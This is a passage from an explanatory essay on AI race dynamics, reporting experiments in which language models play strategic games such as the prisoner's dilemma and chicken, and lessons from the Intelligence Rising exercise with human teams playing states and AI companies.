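A self-interested player should cooperate more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash did so. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 did the opposite, so their choices can't have come only from their own side's payoffs. (Newer models have replaced most of these, so the figures are out of date as a guide to current systems.)

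The wording of the games strongly affected the models' choices. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the rate of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by about 11 percentage points on average. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models cheated in 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas.

They also added institutions to the stories. Across all the games, a trusted mediator who recommended a move to each side raised the rate of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by 3. In chicken, contracts increased crashes from 6 to 38 percent, because the models often drove straight on once they were told that the other driver would swerve. A treaty that assures each side of the other's restraint has the same weakness if the AI race is a game of chicken.

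These results do not forecast what governments would do. A model that plays a defence minister has no voters or generals to deal with and no country to lose. The stories also assign each outcome a value in advance, but governments and their critics disagree about those values. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 2 to 98 percent across models, so a researcher could get almost any forecast by choosing which model to use.

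Pham and colleagues found more reasons for doubt when they had language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human rate, at 54 percent, but nothing predicted its choices well, whereas the best predictor of people's choices was their opponent's last move.

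Pham and colleagues sorted the play of people and models into 11 common patterns. The human players showed all 11, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it chose Unsafe 6 percent of the time if the prompt described its company's executive as cautious and 63 percent if it described the executive as a risk-taker. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could recite the rules almost perfectly but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. A model can therefore make plausible moves without keeping track of the race.

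These experiments are better evidence about AI systems that might advise officials. A minister who asked a model whether to sign a treaty could get different advice from a different model, or from the same model if the minister added a table of payoffs to the question.

### Teams around a table

Root's RAND games were mathematical models with no players. In a strategic exercise, people play presidents and chief executives, and can bargain, lie and change their minds. In one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the exercise's three lead facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

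Companies in these games usually raced. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in private. Companies sided with their own countries, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. This supports the argument behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction that rivals would attack a project they feared, though the threat of attack often failed to prevent the race in these games.

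Teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, whereas many race models assume a single winner. Theft of models or secret methods was among the most common events. When supply-chain disruptions cut off chips, AI progress slowed but didn't stop, and the world became less stable.

Agreements did form, usually because governments imposed cooperation through nationalisation or partnerships with companies. But even players who had agreed to slow down and focus on safety struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between rivals. The facilitators came to think that the best outcomes often depended on a promise that each state would keep its autonomy and political system, whoever built the most powerful AI. They also grew more willing to accept China winning the race if such a promise protected Western states. Similarly,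 in the bargaining models, a security guarantee made a pause easier to keep by reducing the follower's fear of domination.

An exercise like this can reveal moves and events that a model leaves out. For instance, a player may sign an agreement and use it as cover for a secret project, or an American election may bring in a president who drops the previous president's policy. The formal models in earlier sections would not produce such an election because they treat each country as a single actor.

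But how often players make a move in the games is poor evidence of how often it happens in the world. The designers built Intelligence Rising to resemble a race and to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so it isn't surprising that players raced and things went badly. The lessons also come from what the facilitators recalled in a discussion guided by an outside expert. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise them in words such as "often" and "usually", which can't be turned into a rate at which agreements form or fail.

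Organisers could get better evidence by running the same scenario with many groups and changing only one thing. For example, inspectors might catch most breaches in half the groups and few in the other half. Before each game, every player would privately rank a race, a pause and a joint project. Observers would then record how many groups signed an agreement, how many kept it, and whether the players who broke it had ranked the race first. Serving officials would be the most informative players, but they might be reluctant to reveal in a game what they would do in a real negotiation.
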